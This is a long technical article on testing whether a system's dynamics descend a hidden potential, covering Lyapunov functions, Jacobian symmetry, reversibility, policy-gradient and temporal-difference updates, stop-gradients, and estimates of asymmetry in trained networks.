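# Testing whether a system's dynamics descend a hidden potential function

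## What it means for a system to descend a potential

A potential is a function that assigns a number to every state of a system and falls as the system moves, as the height of a marble does when it sinks through syrup to the bottom of a bowl. The idea comes from mechanics and is now also used in chemistry, models of the brain and the training of neural networks, where the potential is usually an error score. (For a learner that maximises a reward, the function rises instead.) Some systems have no potential. For example, some predator and prey populations repeat the same cycle year after year, and no single quantity can keep falling throughout the cycle. Mathematicians, physicists and economists have developed tests that distinguish the two kinds of system without observing the potential itself. These tests are relevant to learners and decision-makers because a system with a single objective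 ought to move as if it were descending, or climbing, a single function.

All of the tests use a few common terms. The state of a system is the list of numbers that determines what it will do next, such as a position on a map or all the weights of a network. For a system that moves smoothly and without chance, a vector field assigns a velocity to every state, and a trajectory is a path that follows those velocities. The gradient of a function V, written ∇V, is the list of its slopes along each coordinate. It points in the direction in which V increases fastest, so −∇V points straight downhill. The Jacobian of a vector field is a square table of how fast each component of the velocity (row) changes with each coordinate (column).

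Many systems are also subject to random disturbances, or noise, so their velocity has an average part, the drift, and a random part. The usual model for a system that hops between separate states is a Markov chain, in which the probability of each next hop depends only on the present state. Noisy systems rarely come to rest, but after a long time the probability of finding the system in each state typically stops changing. This distribution is the system's steady state.

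### Three claims

"The system descends a potential" can mean any of three things, and people often run them together.

(a) The falling-function claim is that some function of the state falls along every trajectory until the system comes to rest. Such a function is called a Lyapunov function, after the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov, who used them to prove that equilibria are stable.

(b) The gradient claim is that the velocity at every state equals −∇V for a single function V. This condition is much stricter, because V now determines the direction and speed of the motion everywhere. Venturi shows in *Conservative and gradient systems* that V falls along any stretch of trajectory by exactly the integral of the squared speed, so the system can never follow a closed orbit. The system's Jacobian is also symmetric, so trajectories cannot spiral into a rest point.

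(c) The reversibility claim is that a record of a noisy system in its steady state looks statistically the same played forwards or backwards. If the noise is equally strong in every direction, with strength D, the drift of a reversible system is −∇V, where V = −D log p and p is the steady-state density. We can then estimate the potential from how often the system visits each state.

### A spiral that always falls

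One small example keeps the claims apart. A point moves in the plane with velocity

x' = −x − wy,  y' = wx − y,

where x' and y' are the rates of change of x and y, and w is a constant. Take the squared distance from the origin, x² + y². Its rate of change is 2x·x' + 2y·y', and after substitution the two terms in w cancel and leave −2(x² + y²). The function therefore falls at every state except the origin, for any w, and the falling-function claim holds. The point's distance from the origin shrinks as e^(−t) while it turns through w radians per unit of time.

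The system is a gradient flow only if there is a function U whose slope is x + wy in the x direction and y − wx in the y direction. The slope in x forces U = x²/2 + wxy + h(y), where h depends only on y. The slope of this U in y is wx + h'(y), which must equal y − wx everywhere, so h'(y) = y − 2wx. But h' cannot depend on x, so w must be zero. The Jacobian shows this more quickly, because its off-diagonal entries are −w and w, and in a gradient field they would be equal.

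The spiral's velocity is the sum of an inward pull, (−x, −y), and a sideways push, w(−y, x). *Helmholtz decomposition and potential functions for n-dimensional analytic vector fields* (Glötzl and Richters, 2023) proves that every vector field with a convergent power series is likewise the sum of a gradient part and a rotation part. The spiral is a simple case because its rotation follows the circles on which x² + y² is constant, so it doesn't change that function. In general, the rotation part can increase the function that the gradient part decreases.

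In *A unified approach to Hamiltonian systems, Poisson systems, gradient systems*, McLachlan, Quispel and Robidoux found the general form of systems in which a function V strictly decreases as the system moves. Under mild conditions, wherever ∇V is nonzero, the velocity equals L∇V for some matrix L that may vary with the state. L must be negative definite, so the motion always has a downhill component, but it need not be symmetric. For the spiral, L has −1/2 on the diagonal and −w/2 and w/2 off it. Plain gradient descent is the case in which L is minus the identity matrix.

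Learning systems can behave like this too. In *Reciprocity Separates Gradient Flow from Rotation in Conservative Physical Learning*, Niu, Bi and van Wyk (2026) analysed a network that routes a fixed amount of flow to its outputs and adjusts the routing by its own physical response to an error signal. They added a controller that twists the error signal before feeding it back. With three outputs, the error on the chosen example then follows the spiral's equations, shrinking at a rate α while rotating at a rate Ω. A single example needs at least three outputs for this, because the outputs always sum to one, so with only two the error can move only along a line. The squared error falls at every instant, yet the learner is not doing gradient descent near its resting point. Over a finite step, the rotation can leave the loss higher or lower than a straight step would, depending on the local curvature.

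### Falling functions and recurrence

If a deterministic system leaves a state and later returns to exactly that state, no function of the state can keep decreasing as the system moves. The function would have to be lower on the second visit than on the first, but its value must be the same because the state is the same. Niu and colleagues cite a standard example, the replicator model of rock-paper-scissors, in which each strategy spreads in proportion to its success and the population shares follow closed orbits.

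A path is a closed orbit only if it returns exactly to its starting point. Each full turn of the spiral multiplies its distance from the origin by e^(−2π/w). With w = 1, one turn leaves 0.2% of the original distance, so the path is clearly not a loop. With w = 100, one turn leaves 94%, and a coarse instrument might well record the spiral as a closed orbit.

Charles Conley proved in 1978 that every flow on a compact space (roughly, one that is bounded and includes its own edges) has a continuous function that decreases along every trajectory outside the flow's chain-recurrent set and stays constant along trajectories inside it. A state is in this set if the system can return to it with the help of arbitrarily small nudges along the way.

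*The Fundamental Theorem of Dynamical Systems* (Lewis, 2025) presents the theorem as a way of separating transient from recurrent behaviour, and warns that the recurrent part can still be extremely complicated. For the spiral on a disc around the origin, the chain-recurrent set is the origin alone. Without the inward pull, the equations become x' = −wy and y' = wx, every state is chain-recurrent, and Conley's function never falls. If the only chain-recurrent states are rest points, the theorem guarantees a function that falls along the trajectory from every other state.

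This makes falling functions easy to obtain. *Existence of complete Lyapunov functions with prescribed orbital derivative* (Giesl, Hafstein and Suhr, 2022) shows that one can even choose in advance how fast the function falls on any compact set outside the chain-recurrent set. The function is also not unique. With w = 1, the spiral lowers both x² + y² and x² + 2y², whose rate of change is −2x² + 2xy − 4y², which is negative everywhere but the origin. These functions rank states differently. The point (0, 1) is lower than (1.2, 0) on the first, 1 against 1.44, but higher on the second, 2 against 1.44. So finding a function that a learner always lowers does not establish that it is the learner's objective. The gradient claim is more informative because, once we settle what counts as a gradient, the velocities determine V up to an additive constant.

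### Gradients and the measurement of distance

The direction of steepest descent gives the largest drop for a step of a given length, so it depends on how one measures length. *On the choice of metric in gradient-based theories of brain function* (Surace, Pfister and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with a mountaineer whose map is sheared, so that a route drawn at right angles to the map's contour lines is not the steepest route on the mountain. A metric assigns to each state a symmetric positive definite matrix M, which sets the length of small steps there, and gradient descent in that metric has velocity −M⁻¹∇V. In ordinary gradient descent M is the identity, and giving each weight its own learning rate is equivalent to choosing a diagonal M. The tester therefore has to fix the metric before testing, and an asymmetric Jacobian rules out only a gradient in that metric.

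Changing the units of one coordinate can change whether a system passes the symmetry test. Pedergnana and Noiray (2023), in *Smooth transformations and ruling out closed orbits in planar systems*, discuss a family of systems that includes x' = y, y' = 4x. The off-diagonal entries of its Jacobian are 1 and 4, so it fails the test. If the second coordinate is measured in units twice as large, so that u = y/2, the system becomes x' = 2u, u' = 2x, whose Jacobian is symmetric and whose potential is −2xu.

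Searching for a metric that works is useless as a test, because away from rest points the search always succeeds when some function decreases along the motion. Shoji, Suzuki and Kozachkov (2024), in *Is All Learning (Natural) Gradient Descent?*, proved that any continuous-time learning rule that lowers a loss is gradient descent on that loss in some metric. Their recipe for constructing the metric requires only that the update and the downhill direction make an angle of less than 90 degrees. For the spiral with w = 1 and the loss (x² + y²)/2, the recipe gives the matrix with rows (1.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5) at the state (1, 0). Multiplying the velocity there, (−1, 1), by this matrix gives (−1, 0), which is the downhill direction. At the state (0, 1), the recipe gives a different matrix, with rows (0.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 1.5).

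Those matrices are constant along each ray from the origin but differ between rays, so no value of M fits them all at the origin, where the rays meet. Bárta shows in *Every evolution equation with a strict Lyapunov function is a gradient system* that a system with a strictly falling function is a gradient system in some metric everywhere except at its rest points. He also proves that no such metric can include a rest point where the Jacobian is invertible and has a complex eigenvalue, whichever twice-differentiable falling function is used. Eigenvalues give the rates of growth, decay and rotation near a rest point, and a complex one means rotation. The spiral's eigenvalues are −1 ± iw, so no metric that covers the origin removes its asymmetry. Pedergnana and Noiray's system has real eigenvalues, 2 and −2, and a change of units removes its asymmetry.

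Brooks and Maas (2022), in *Characterisation of gradient flows for a given functional*, show when a system is a gradient flow of a function chosen in advance. Under mild smoothness conditions, and with a single rest point at the function's minimum, a metric that makes the system a gradient flow exists exactly when the function decreases along the motion everywhere else and the linearized motion at the minimum is symmetric in the inner product given by the function's Hessian.

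### Noise and reversibility

A steady-state density p always defines a function, −log p, even if that function has nothing to do with the motion. Suppose a Markov chain has three states in a ring and hops clockwise at a rate of 2 per unit time and anticlockwise at a rate of 1. By symmetry it spends a third of its time in each state, so −log p is flat. Yet there is a steady net flow clockwise, and anyone watching a record of the motion could tell which way time runs. The noisy spiral has the same problem. With equal noise in both directions, its steady state is the same round hump for every w, but the motion is reversible only when w = 0.

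The chain does have a function that decreases over time, but it depends on the whole probability distribution. Relative entropy, which measures how far the present distribution is from the steady one, decreases for every Markov chain on a finite set that can get from any state to any other. Brooks and Maas recount earlier work showing that if the chain is reversible, its distribution follows a gradient flow of relative entropy in a suitable metric. Helge Dietert proved the converse, that only reversible chains do. In the ring, the distribution spirals toward the uniform one, with eigenvalues −4.5 ± 0.87i. Relative entropy falls throughout, but no metric makes the motion a gradient flow.

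### Which test fits which evidence

Which claim a tester can refute depends on what they can observe. With a formula or a network, the tester can compute the velocities directly and check whether they are the negative gradient of a potential. With records of a noisy system, the tester can check whether the dynamics are reversible. A system that isn't reversible may still have a drift that lowers some function everywhere, as the noisy spiral does. Choices have no velocity, so the tester looks instead for a utility function, a score that every choice raises.

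| What the tester can observe | Test | What a failure rules out |
|---|---|---|
| The formula for the update | Symmetry of the Jacobian at every state | The gradient claim (b), in the chosen metric |
| A trained network, at any input the tester likes | Size of the Jacobian's antisymmetric part; circulation, the integral of the field round a closed loop | The gradient claim (b), in the chosen metric |
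| Counts of transitions between separate states | Kolmogorov's cycle criterion: equal products of transition probabilities in both directions round every cycle | The reversibility claim (c) |
| A recording of a noisy trajectory | Entropy production: how far the record differs statistically from its own reversal | The reversibility claim (c) |
| An agent's choices | Consistency, such as choosing A over C after choosing A over B and B over C | The falling-function claim (a), with a utility that rises in place of a function that falls |

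## Testing an update rule whose formula is known

When a formula gives the update at every state, a tester can work out on paper whether it is a gradient. Most learning rules are partly random, for example in their choice of training examples, so the calculation uses the expected update, which is the average over that randomness. The expected update is a vector field on the learner's parameter space.

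### The symmetry condition

Suppose that an update F, with components F₁ to Fₙ, is the gradient of some function J of the parameters θ₁ to θₙ. (If the rule descends, J is minus the potential.) Then F₁ is the slope of J along θ₁, and F₂ is its slope along θ₂. Differentiating F₁ with respect to θ₂ gives a second derivative of J, along θ₁ first and θ₂ second. Differentiating F₂ with respect to θ₁ gives the same second derivative in the opposite order. The Clairaut–Schwarz theorem guarantees that the order makes no difference if the second derivatives of J are continuous. Every pair of parameters must therefore satisfy

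∂Fᵢ/∂θⱼ = ∂Fⱼ/∂θᵢ,

which means that the Jacobian is symmetric.

With n parameters there are n(n − 1)/2 of these equations at every state. A gradient has to satisfy all of them at every state, so F fails the test if one pair is unequal at one state. If the derivatives of F are continuous near that state, no function has F as its gradient, even on a small region around it.

A gradient field can have an asymmetric Jacobian at a point where the Jacobian is discontinuous. Take the function xy(x² − y²)/(x² + y²), with the value 0 at the origin. Its slope along x is −y on the y-axis, and its slope along y is x on the x-axis. The two cross-derivatives at the origin are therefore −1 and 1, although the Jacobian of its gradient is symmetric at all other points. If asymmetry appears only at an isolated kink like this one, the tester should compute the circulation around loops instead.

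### Rebuilding the potential

The converse holds too, with a condition on the region. If the Jacobian is symmetric throughout a region without holes, F is the gradient of some function there. Mathematicians call this the Poincaré lemma, and its proof is also a recipe for finding the function. Choose a base point a, let J be zero there, and find J at any other point x by adding up the part of F that lies along the straight line from a to x:

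J(x) = ∫₀¹ F(a + s(x − a)) · (x − a) ds.

To see why this works, we can put the base point at the origin and differentiate J with respect to xᵢ. The integrand becomes Fᵢ(sx) + s Σⱼ xⱼ ∂Fⱼ/∂xᵢ, with the derivatives taken at the point sx. Because the Jacobian is symmetric, we can replace ∂Fⱼ/∂xᵢ with ∂Fᵢ/∂xⱼ. The integrand is then the derivative of s·Fᵢ(sx) with respect to s, and its integral from 0 to 1 is Fᵢ(x).

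For example, the field (2xy + y², x² + 2xy) has both cross-derivatives equal to 2x + 2y. Along the line from the origin to (x, y), each component at the point (sx, sy) is s² times its value at (x, y). The integral of s² from 0 to 1 is 1/3, so

J = (1/3)[(2xy + y²)x + (x² + 2xy)y] = x²y + xy².

The slopes of this function are 2xy + y² and x² + 2xy, as they should be.

The recipe produces a function whether or not F is a gradient, so the last step is always to differentiate that function and compare the result with F. For the previous section's spiral, with velocity (−x − wy, wx − y), the terms in w cancel inside the integral, and the recipe gives −(x² + y²)/2. The gradient of that function is (−x, −y), which is the spiral's inward pull without its rotation.

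### Regions with holes

The field (−y, x)/(x² + y²) is defined everywhere in the plane except the origin. Its cross-derivatives both equal (y² − x²)/(x² + y²)², so its Jacobian is symmetric wherever it is defined. But on a circle of radius R around the origin, the field has length 1/R and points along the circle. The circle's length is 2πR, so the circulation is 2π for every R. If the field were the gradient of a function, that function would gain 2π on each lap and also return to its starting value, which is impossible. A system with this velocity orbits the origin forever, even though the Jacobian is symmetric at every point of the orbit.

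Near any single point, the field is the gradient of the angle measured from the positive x-axis. This angle is not a single-valued function on the whole region, because it changes by 2π with each turn around the origin. If we cut the plane along the negative x-axis and don't let the system cross the cut, the angle is an ordinary function running from −π to π, and the field is its gradient.

A region has no holes in the relevant sense if every loop in it can shrink to a point without leaving it. A circle round the missing origin can't. In three-dimensional space, a missing point doesn't create a hole, because a loop can slip past it, but a missing line does. When the tester has to exclude states where the formula breaks down, a symmetric Jacobian on the remaining states is not enough to guarantee a potential. In the plane, the tester also has to compute the circulation round one loop for each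 hole. If every circulation is zero, a potential exists.

### The policy gradient without its outer discount

The best-known case where this test overturned a common assumption comes from reinforcement learning. An agent moves through a series of states, chooses an action in each, and receives rewards until the episode ends. Its policy, which has parameters θ, gives the probability of each action in each state. The undiscounted return is the sum of the rewards. The discounted return first multiplies the reward at step t by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less.

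The policy gradient theorem gives the gradient of the expected discounted return:

E[ Σₜ γᵗ ψ(Sₜ, Aₜ) Q(Sₜ, Aₜ) ].

ψ is the direction in parameter space that makes the action Aₜ more likely in the state Sₜ, and Q is the expected discounted sum of rewards from that step onwards. The discount appears both inside Q and as the outer factor γᵗ. With γ = 0.99, the outer factor cuts the weight of step 500 to 0.7%. Programmers usually leave the outer factor out, because with it an agent would learn almost nothing from the later part of a long episode.

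*Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?* (Nota and Thomas, 2020, revised October 2026) examines the eight policy gradient algorithms in a popular software library. All eight omit the outer factor, and only one of the accompanying papers mentions this. The papers that introduced A3C and ACKTR wrongly present the shortened formula as the gradient of the expected discounted return. Thomas had left open in 2014 whether the shortened formula is the gradient of some other objective. Nota and Thomas proved that in general no such objective exists.

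The counterexample has two states in which the agent acts. In the first, action 1 leads to the second state and action 2 ends the episode. In the second, action 1 earns a reward of 1, action 2 earns nothing, and the episode ends either way. The agent takes action 1 with probability σ(θ₁) in the first state and σ(θ₂) in the second, where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

Seen from the first state, action 1 is worth γσ(θ₂), because the reward is one step away and arrives with probability σ(θ₂). Seen from the second state, action 1 is worth 1, and the agent reaches that state with probability σ(θ₁). The expected update without the outer factor is therefore

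F₁ = γσ′(θ₁)σ(θ₂), F₂ = σ(θ₁)σ′(θ₂),

where σ′ is the slope of σ. The cross-derivatives are γσ′(θ₁)σ′(θ₂) for F₁ and σ′(θ₁)σ′(θ₂) for F₂. Their difference, which in two dimensions is the curl of the field, is

∂F₂/∂θ₁ − ∂F₁/∂θ₂ = (1 − γ)σ′(θ₁)σ′(θ₂).

Since σ′ is positive everywhere, the curl is positive at all parameter values for any γ below 1. If the update included the outer factor, F₂ would also have a factor of γ, and the update would be the gradient of γσ(θ₁)σ(θ₂).

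Let γ = 0.9 and θ₁ = θ₂ = 0, so σ = 0.5 and σ′ = 0.25. The update is (0.1125, 0.125), the cross-derivatives are 0.05625 and 0.0625, and the curl is 0.00625.

The circulation shows the same failure without any derivatives. Take a rectangle whose sides run from a₁ to b₁ in θ₁ and from a₂ to b₂ in θ₂, and write Δ₁ and Δ₂ for the changes in σ(θ₁) and σ(θ₂) along those sides. The four sides, anticlockwise from the bottom, contribute γσ(a₂)Δ₁, σ(b₁)Δ₂, −γσ(b₂)Δ₁ and −σ(a₁)Δ₂. The two terms in γ add up to −γΔ₁Δ₂ and the other two to Δ₁Δ₂, so the total is

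(1 − γ)Δ₁Δ₂.

If both parameters run from −2 to 2, each σ changes by 0.762, and with γ = 0.9 the sides contribute 0.082, 0.671, −0.604 and −0.091, which sum to 0.058. A line integral therefore cannot reconstruct the objective. From the lower left corner to the upper right, the integral is 0.753 if θ₁ changes first and 0.695 if θ₂ changes first, a difference of 0.058, so it does not give the upper right corner a single value.

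The source of the asymmetry is easier to see in another form of the update. Nota and Thomas show that it equals Σ d(s)∇V(s), summed over states, where V(s) is the expected discounted return from state s. The weight d(s) is the probability of starting in s plus (1 − γ) times the expected number of later visits to s. If the weights were constants, this would be the gradient of Σ d(s)V(s). But the weights depend on the policy, because the policy determines which states the agent reaches, and the update omits that dependence. In general, a field h∇V has curl

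(∂h/∂θ₁)(∂V/∂θ₂) − (∂h/∂θ₂)(∂V/∂θ₁),

which is zero only where the slopes of the weight h and of V are parallel or one of them vanishes. In the example, the second state has h = (1 − γ)σ(θ₁) and V = σ(θ₂), and their slopes are at right angles. The result is not universal, however. In episodes of a single step, for instance, the outer factor is always 1 and omitting it changes nothing.

### An update with no objective that still improves the return

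In the two-state example the undiscounted return is J = σ(θ₁)σ(θ₂), the probability of taking action 1 twice. Its slopes are σ′(θ₁)σ(θ₂) and σ(θ₁)σ′(θ₂). The update F is therefore the gradient of J with its first component multiplied by γ, or

F = diag(γ, 1)∇J.

As the parameters move along F, the return changes at the rate ∇J · F = γ(∂J/∂θ₁)² + (∂J/∂θ₂)². The second term is positive everywhere, so the return rises at every setting of the parameters, for any γ. At θ₁ = θ₂ = 0 with γ = 0.9, the update points 3 degrees away from the true gradient. The update is gradient ascent in which θ₁ learns a little more slowly than θ₂. For γ above 0, one fixed change of units removes this asymmetry over the whole plane.

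Part of this carries over to larger problems. Suppose that no two states share parameters. The formulas with and without the outer factor then differ only in how heavily they count visits to each state. For any γ above 0, the update to a given state's parameters is the true discounted gradient for those parameters times a positive number. A small enough step therefore never lowers the discounted return, and raises it unless the true gradient is zero. So the asymmetric Jacobian doesn't show that the agent is failing to improve.

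### A gradient of the wrong function

Sharing parameters across states removes this protection. In an example from Nota and Thomas, a single parameter θ sets the probability of action 1 to p = σ(θ) in every state. In the first state, action 1 earns 1 and action 2 earns −1. In the second, action 1 earns −2 followed by 100 a step later, and action 2 earns 2 followed by −100. Every episode passes through both states. Action 1 is clearly better in the first state, and much better over the whole episode.

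With γ = 0, the agent credits each action only with its immediate reward. The first state contributes 2p(1 − p) to the update and the second contributes −4p(1 − p), so the total is

F = −2p(1 − p).

This is negative for every θ. The parameter falls without limit, and p tends to 0. The discounted return, 2p − 1, tends to −1, and the undiscounted return, 198p − 99, tends to −99. Both are the lowest values any policy can reach.

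Yet this update passes the gradient test. A field with one component has no cross-derivatives to compare, and every continuous function of one variable has an antiderivative. Here the antiderivative is 1 − 2p, which is the expected sum of the first two rewards. The learner climbs this single objective at every step, but the objective leaves out the third reward, which is worth 100 either way, because with γ = 0 the update never connects that reward to the action that earned it. Nota and Thomas set γ to 0 for simplicity, and note that long tasks produce similar failures with γ at 0.99 or higher. They also argue that shared parameters are the normal case, since any policy that uses a neural network has them.

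In a second example from the same paper, an agent takes a reward of 1 now with probability p, and otherwise gets a reward of 2 several steps later. With γ = 1/2, the update is exactly the gradient of a recognised objective, the discounted return, which equals (1 + p)/2. The update therefore drives p to 1, which is the best policy for the discounted return but the worst for the undiscounted return, 2 − p.

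The omitted factor matters less as γ approaches 1. In *On the Convergence of Discounted Policy Gradient Methods*, Nota (2022) wrote the update as the gradient of the undiscounted return minus an error, and proved that this error is at most a constant times 1 − γ. In the two-state example the error is ((1 − γ)σ′(θ₁)σ(θ₂), 0), which is (0.0125, 0) at the origin when γ = 0.9. A learner that raises γ towards 1 as it shrinks its steps can therefore keep the usual guarantee of gradient ascent, that the gradient of the return tends to zero. For example, it can use a step size of 1/i and a discount of 1 − 1/i at the i-th update. The proof assumes a bound on how sharply the policy responds to its parameters, and Nota acknowledges that standard neural networks rarely satisfy it.

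### Temporal-difference learning

Temporal-difference learning estimates how much reward to expect from each state. After a move from state s to state s′ with reward r, the basic rule, TD(0), adds to the estimate V(s) a small multiple of

r + γV(s′) − V(s).

This update is a step to reduce the squared difference between V(s) and a target, r + γV(s′), with the target treated as a fixed number even though it contains the estimate V(s′).

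Suppose each state s has its own estimate V(s). Let d(s) be the fraction of time that the process spends in s, and P(s, s′) the probability of moving from s to s′. The derivative of the expected update to V(s) with respect to V(s′) is γd(s)P(s, s′), and the derivative of the expected update to V(s′) with respect to V(s) is γd(s′)P(s′, s). For γ above 0, these are equal exactly when moves from s to s′ are as frequent as moves from s′ to s. The expected update is therefore a gradient if and only if the process whose rewards it predicts satisfies detailed balance, meaning that the process has the same statistics forwards and backwards in time.

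Suppose the process is the previous section's three-state ring, which steps clockwise with probability 2/3 and anticlockwise with probability 1/3, and that γ = 0.9. The cross-derivatives are then 0.2 and 0.1. The Jacobian's eigenvalues are −0.033 and −0.483 ± 0.087i, so the estimates rotate slightly as they settle.

The estimates do converge, on this ring and in general. Each state's target is a reward plus γ times an average of other estimates, so the target's error is at most γ times the largest error of any estimate. The update therefore moves the worst estimate towards a target with a smaller error. This makes the largest error a Lyapunov function for the expected update, although the update has no potential.

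Large problems need a formula with fewer parameters than states. Nota and Thomas describe a 1997 result by John Tsitsiklis and Benjamin Van Roy for estimates that are linear in their parameters. If the learner samples states as often as its own policy visits them, TD(0) converges to a single solution, whose error is at most a fixed multiple, dependent on γ, of the smallest error the formula allows. The guarantee doesn't extend to nonlinear formulas in general, and TD(0) can diverge with them.

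### Stop-gradients and flow maps

A stop-gradient is an instruction in machine-learning software that keeps the value of a term in the loss but treats the term as a constant when computing derivatives. Applying it to the target gives TD(0). Shen, Goldstein and colleagues (2026), in *How I learned to stop worrying and love StopGrads*, studied its use in training flow maps. Some image generators turn random noise into a picture by moving it along a smooth path in many small steps. A flow map speeds this up by jumping directly from the position at time t to the position at a later time u. The network learns the average velocity over the jump, and its training target contains the network's own derivatives, with a stop-gradient applied to them.

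The state here is a function, so the Jacobian has infinitely many entries, but one unequal pair is still enough to rule out a potential. Shen and colleagues choose two directions in which to perturb the network's output and compare how the update responds. For a method called MeanFlow, they start from a network whose output is zero and use the directions t² and t. If training draws t and u uniformly from all pairs with t below u, a small push along t² changes the update's component along t at a rate of −1/30. A push along t changes its component along t² at a rate of −1/15. These rates would be equal if the update were a gradient. Similar pairs of directions rule out an objective for three more flow-map methods.

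All four methods nevertheless converge in an idealised setting where the network can represent any function and is trained in infinitely small steps. Shen and colleagues solved the training dynamics exactly. After training time τ, MeanFlow's learned map follows the true path for a fraction 1 − e^(−τ) of the interval from t to u and uses the untrained network's jump for the rest. At τ = 3, the true path covers 95% of the interval. The proofs for the other three methods assume the network has already learned the correct velocity at each moment.

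Without the stop-gradient, MeanFlow's update is the ordinary gradient of its loss, so it descends a single function. However, Shen and colleagues prove that the true flow map is not a stationary point of this descent, even in a one-dimensional example with bell-shaped distributions. This happens because the loss replaces the average velocity at a point with the velocity of one random sample, which adds a term to the squared error that depends on the network. The stop-gradient keeps the update from following that term's gradient. A loss that used the average velocity would have the true flow map as its minimum.

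The theory doesn't directly cover practical networks, which are finite. Shen and colleagues trained image generators on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, and scored them by Fréchet inception distance, where lower is better. With 100 sampling steps, one of their stop-gradient methods scored 2.8 and used about half the memory of the corresponding method with an ordinary gradient, which scored 4.9.

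### Rules that only nearly have a loss

The popular program UMAP draws complicated data as points on a page. It pulls similar points together and pushes each point away from others picked at random. Damrich and Hamprecht (2021), in *On UMAP's true loss function*, found that the randomly picked points don't move in response, so point i is repelled from point j in proportion to i's total similarity to the rest of the data, while j is repelled from i in proportion to j's total. The cross-derivatives therefore differ unless the two totals are equal. In practice the totals are usually close.

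The update is also not differentiable where two points coincide. Excluding those arrangements leaves a hole like the missing origin above, because in two dimensions one point can travel around another. So even if the totals were equal, a tester could not infer a loss from symmetry alone. Damrich and Hamprecht wrote down an explicit loss whose gradient is the expected update if the randomly picked points move too. The pictures look much the same with this change.

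The explicit loss differs from the one that UMAP's designers published. In a run on gene-activity data from the worm *C. elegans*, the published loss rose for much of the optimisation while the explicit loss fell. The published formula gives repulsion between a pair of points an average weight of 0.9999, whereas the largest weight the program effectively applies is 0.0043.

Numerical approximation can also mean that a program's updates no longer descend an objective. Programmers sometimes write the forward pass, which computes the loss, separately from the backward pass, which computes the derivatives, so the two may not match. In *Same Loss, Different Gradients*, Peng, Peng and colleagues (2026) found such a mismatch in classifiers that rely on Bessel functions, which take a lot of computation to evaluate exactly. Two versions of the program gave losses that were identical to the last bit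 but different gradients.

An incorrect derivative of one variable still has an antiderivative, so the mismatch can break the symmetry of the cross-derivatives only when the program combines several classes. The program then weights the slopes from the backward pass by the class probabilities from the forward pass. Let v be the probability-weighted average of the true slopes of the class scores, and w the same average of the slopes that the backward pass supplies. Peng and colleagues show that the difference between the cross-derivatives for coordinates i and j is vᵢwⱼ − wᵢvⱼ, which is zero when v and w are parallel. A backward pass that is wrong by the same factor for every class therefore still follows a gradient.

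Over 1,000 updates from the same starting point, the two versions drifted to different parameters, but their final accuracy was similar. On one unbalanced set of images, the matched version reached 84.7% and the mismatched version 83.8%. On another, the mismatched version scored higher, 53.3% to 52.9%.

The last case shows that a missing objective can do real damage. Evolution strategies train a network without derivatives by adding random noise to the weights and moving them towards the perturbations that score well. If the noise is equally likely to point in every direction, the average update is the gradient of a smoothed version of the score. EGGROLL, a recent method for large language models, saves memory by using low-rank noise matrices, often a single column times a single row.

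Kaya and Hashemi (2026), in *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, proved that only noise with no preferred direction guarantees that the average update is a gradient for every score function. They also constructed a sum-of-cosines score on a two-by-two weight matrix for which the average rank-one update pushes the weights away from a strict local maximum, with a positive eigenvalue of about 0.029. Rank-two noise makes the same maximum attracting again. On any quadratic score, the average update equals the true gradient at every rank. For other smooth scores, the error specific to low rank scales with the squared noise size divided by the rank.

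## Measuring the asymmetry of a trained network

In this section, the state is the network's input, such as the positions of all the atoms in a drop of water, and the output is the force or velocity at that state. A trained network can have millions of weights, so we can't read off its cross-derivatives as we can for a short formula. But a tester can evaluate the network at any input and can usually differentiate it there with machine-learning software. Unless its design forces the output to be a gradient, a trained network almost never has an exactly symmetric Jacobian, so testers measure how large the asymmetry is and ask whether it matters.

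### The asymmetry ratio

Every square matrix J is the sum of a symmetric part, S = (J + Jᵀ)/2, and an antisymmetric part, A = (J − Jᵀ)/2, where Jᵀ is J with its rows and columns swapped. Write ‖J‖ for the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The asymmetry ratio is

λ = ‖A‖ / ‖J‖.

Since ‖J‖² = ‖S‖² + ‖A‖², λ lies between 0, for a gradient field, and 1, for a Jacobian with no symmetric part. The spiral from the first section has λ = w/√(1 + w²), which is 0.10 for w = 0.1 and 0.71 for w = 1. Some papers instead report λ², the share of ‖J‖² that comes from A, which makes the asymmetry look smaller: a share of 1% corresponds to λ = 0.1.

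A large matrix of independent random entries, with mean zero and equal variance, also has λ close to 0.71. Half the difference between two such entries has half the variance of either one, so ‖A‖² is about half of ‖J‖², and λ is about √(1/2) ≈ 0.71. An untrained network typically has λ near this value.

Like the symmetry test, the ratio depends on the units of the coordinates. For Pedergnana and Noiray's system, x' = y, y' = 4x, the change of units reduces λ from 0.51 to 0. The ratio also applies to only one state at a time, so testers usually average it over states the system is likely to visit.

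### Estimating the ratio without the Jacobian

A colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 numbers, so a network that maps such photographs to velocities has a Jacobian J with 9.4 million entries. Software can avoid computing them all by multiplying J or its transpose by a vector v. A forward derivative product gives Jv, the change in the output as the input moves along v. A reverse derivative product gives Jᵀv, the change in the sum of the outputs, weighted by v, as each input moves. Each product takes only a few times as much computation as evaluating the network.

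Choose each component of v independently at random, as +1 or −1. For any matrix M, expanding |Mv|² gives terms that contain the products vⱼvₖ. These average to 0 when j and k differ and always equal 1 when they are the same, so the mean of |Mv|² is ‖M‖². Putting M = J − Jᵀ, which is 2A, gives

mean of |Jv − Jᵀv|² = 4‖A‖², and mean of |Jv|² = ‖J‖².

The temporal-difference learner on the three-state ring has a Jacobian with −1/3 on the diagonal, 0.2 for each clockwise step and 0.1 for each anticlockwise step. Of the eight possible choices of v, (1, 1, 1) and its negative make Jv − Jᵀv zero, and the other six give it a squared length of 0.08. The mean is 0.06, so ‖A‖² = 0.06/4 = 0.015. The squared length of Jv is 0.003 for the first two vectors and 0.643 for the other six, so its mean is 0.483. The ratio is therefore √(0.015/0.483) = 0.18. A tester who tried only (1, 1, 1) would have wrongly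 concluded that the field was a gradient, so it is safer to average both squared lengths over many random vectors before dividing.

If the tester can query the field F but not differentiate it, they can still estimate ‖A‖² from pairs of random vectors u and v. For each pair, uᵀJv − vᵀJu equals 2uᵀAv, and the mean of its square is again 4‖A‖². The tester can approximate Jv by (F(x + hv) − F(x − hv))/2h for a small h, and Ju in the same way, which takes four evaluations of F per pair. The difference uᵀJv − vᵀJu, multiplied by h², is approximately the circulation round a small parallelogram with sides hv and hu, so this method is a randomised loop test. It is noisier than using derivative products because each pair gives only one number. With 200 pairs, the error in ‖A‖² is typically about 10%.

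### The floor set by rounding

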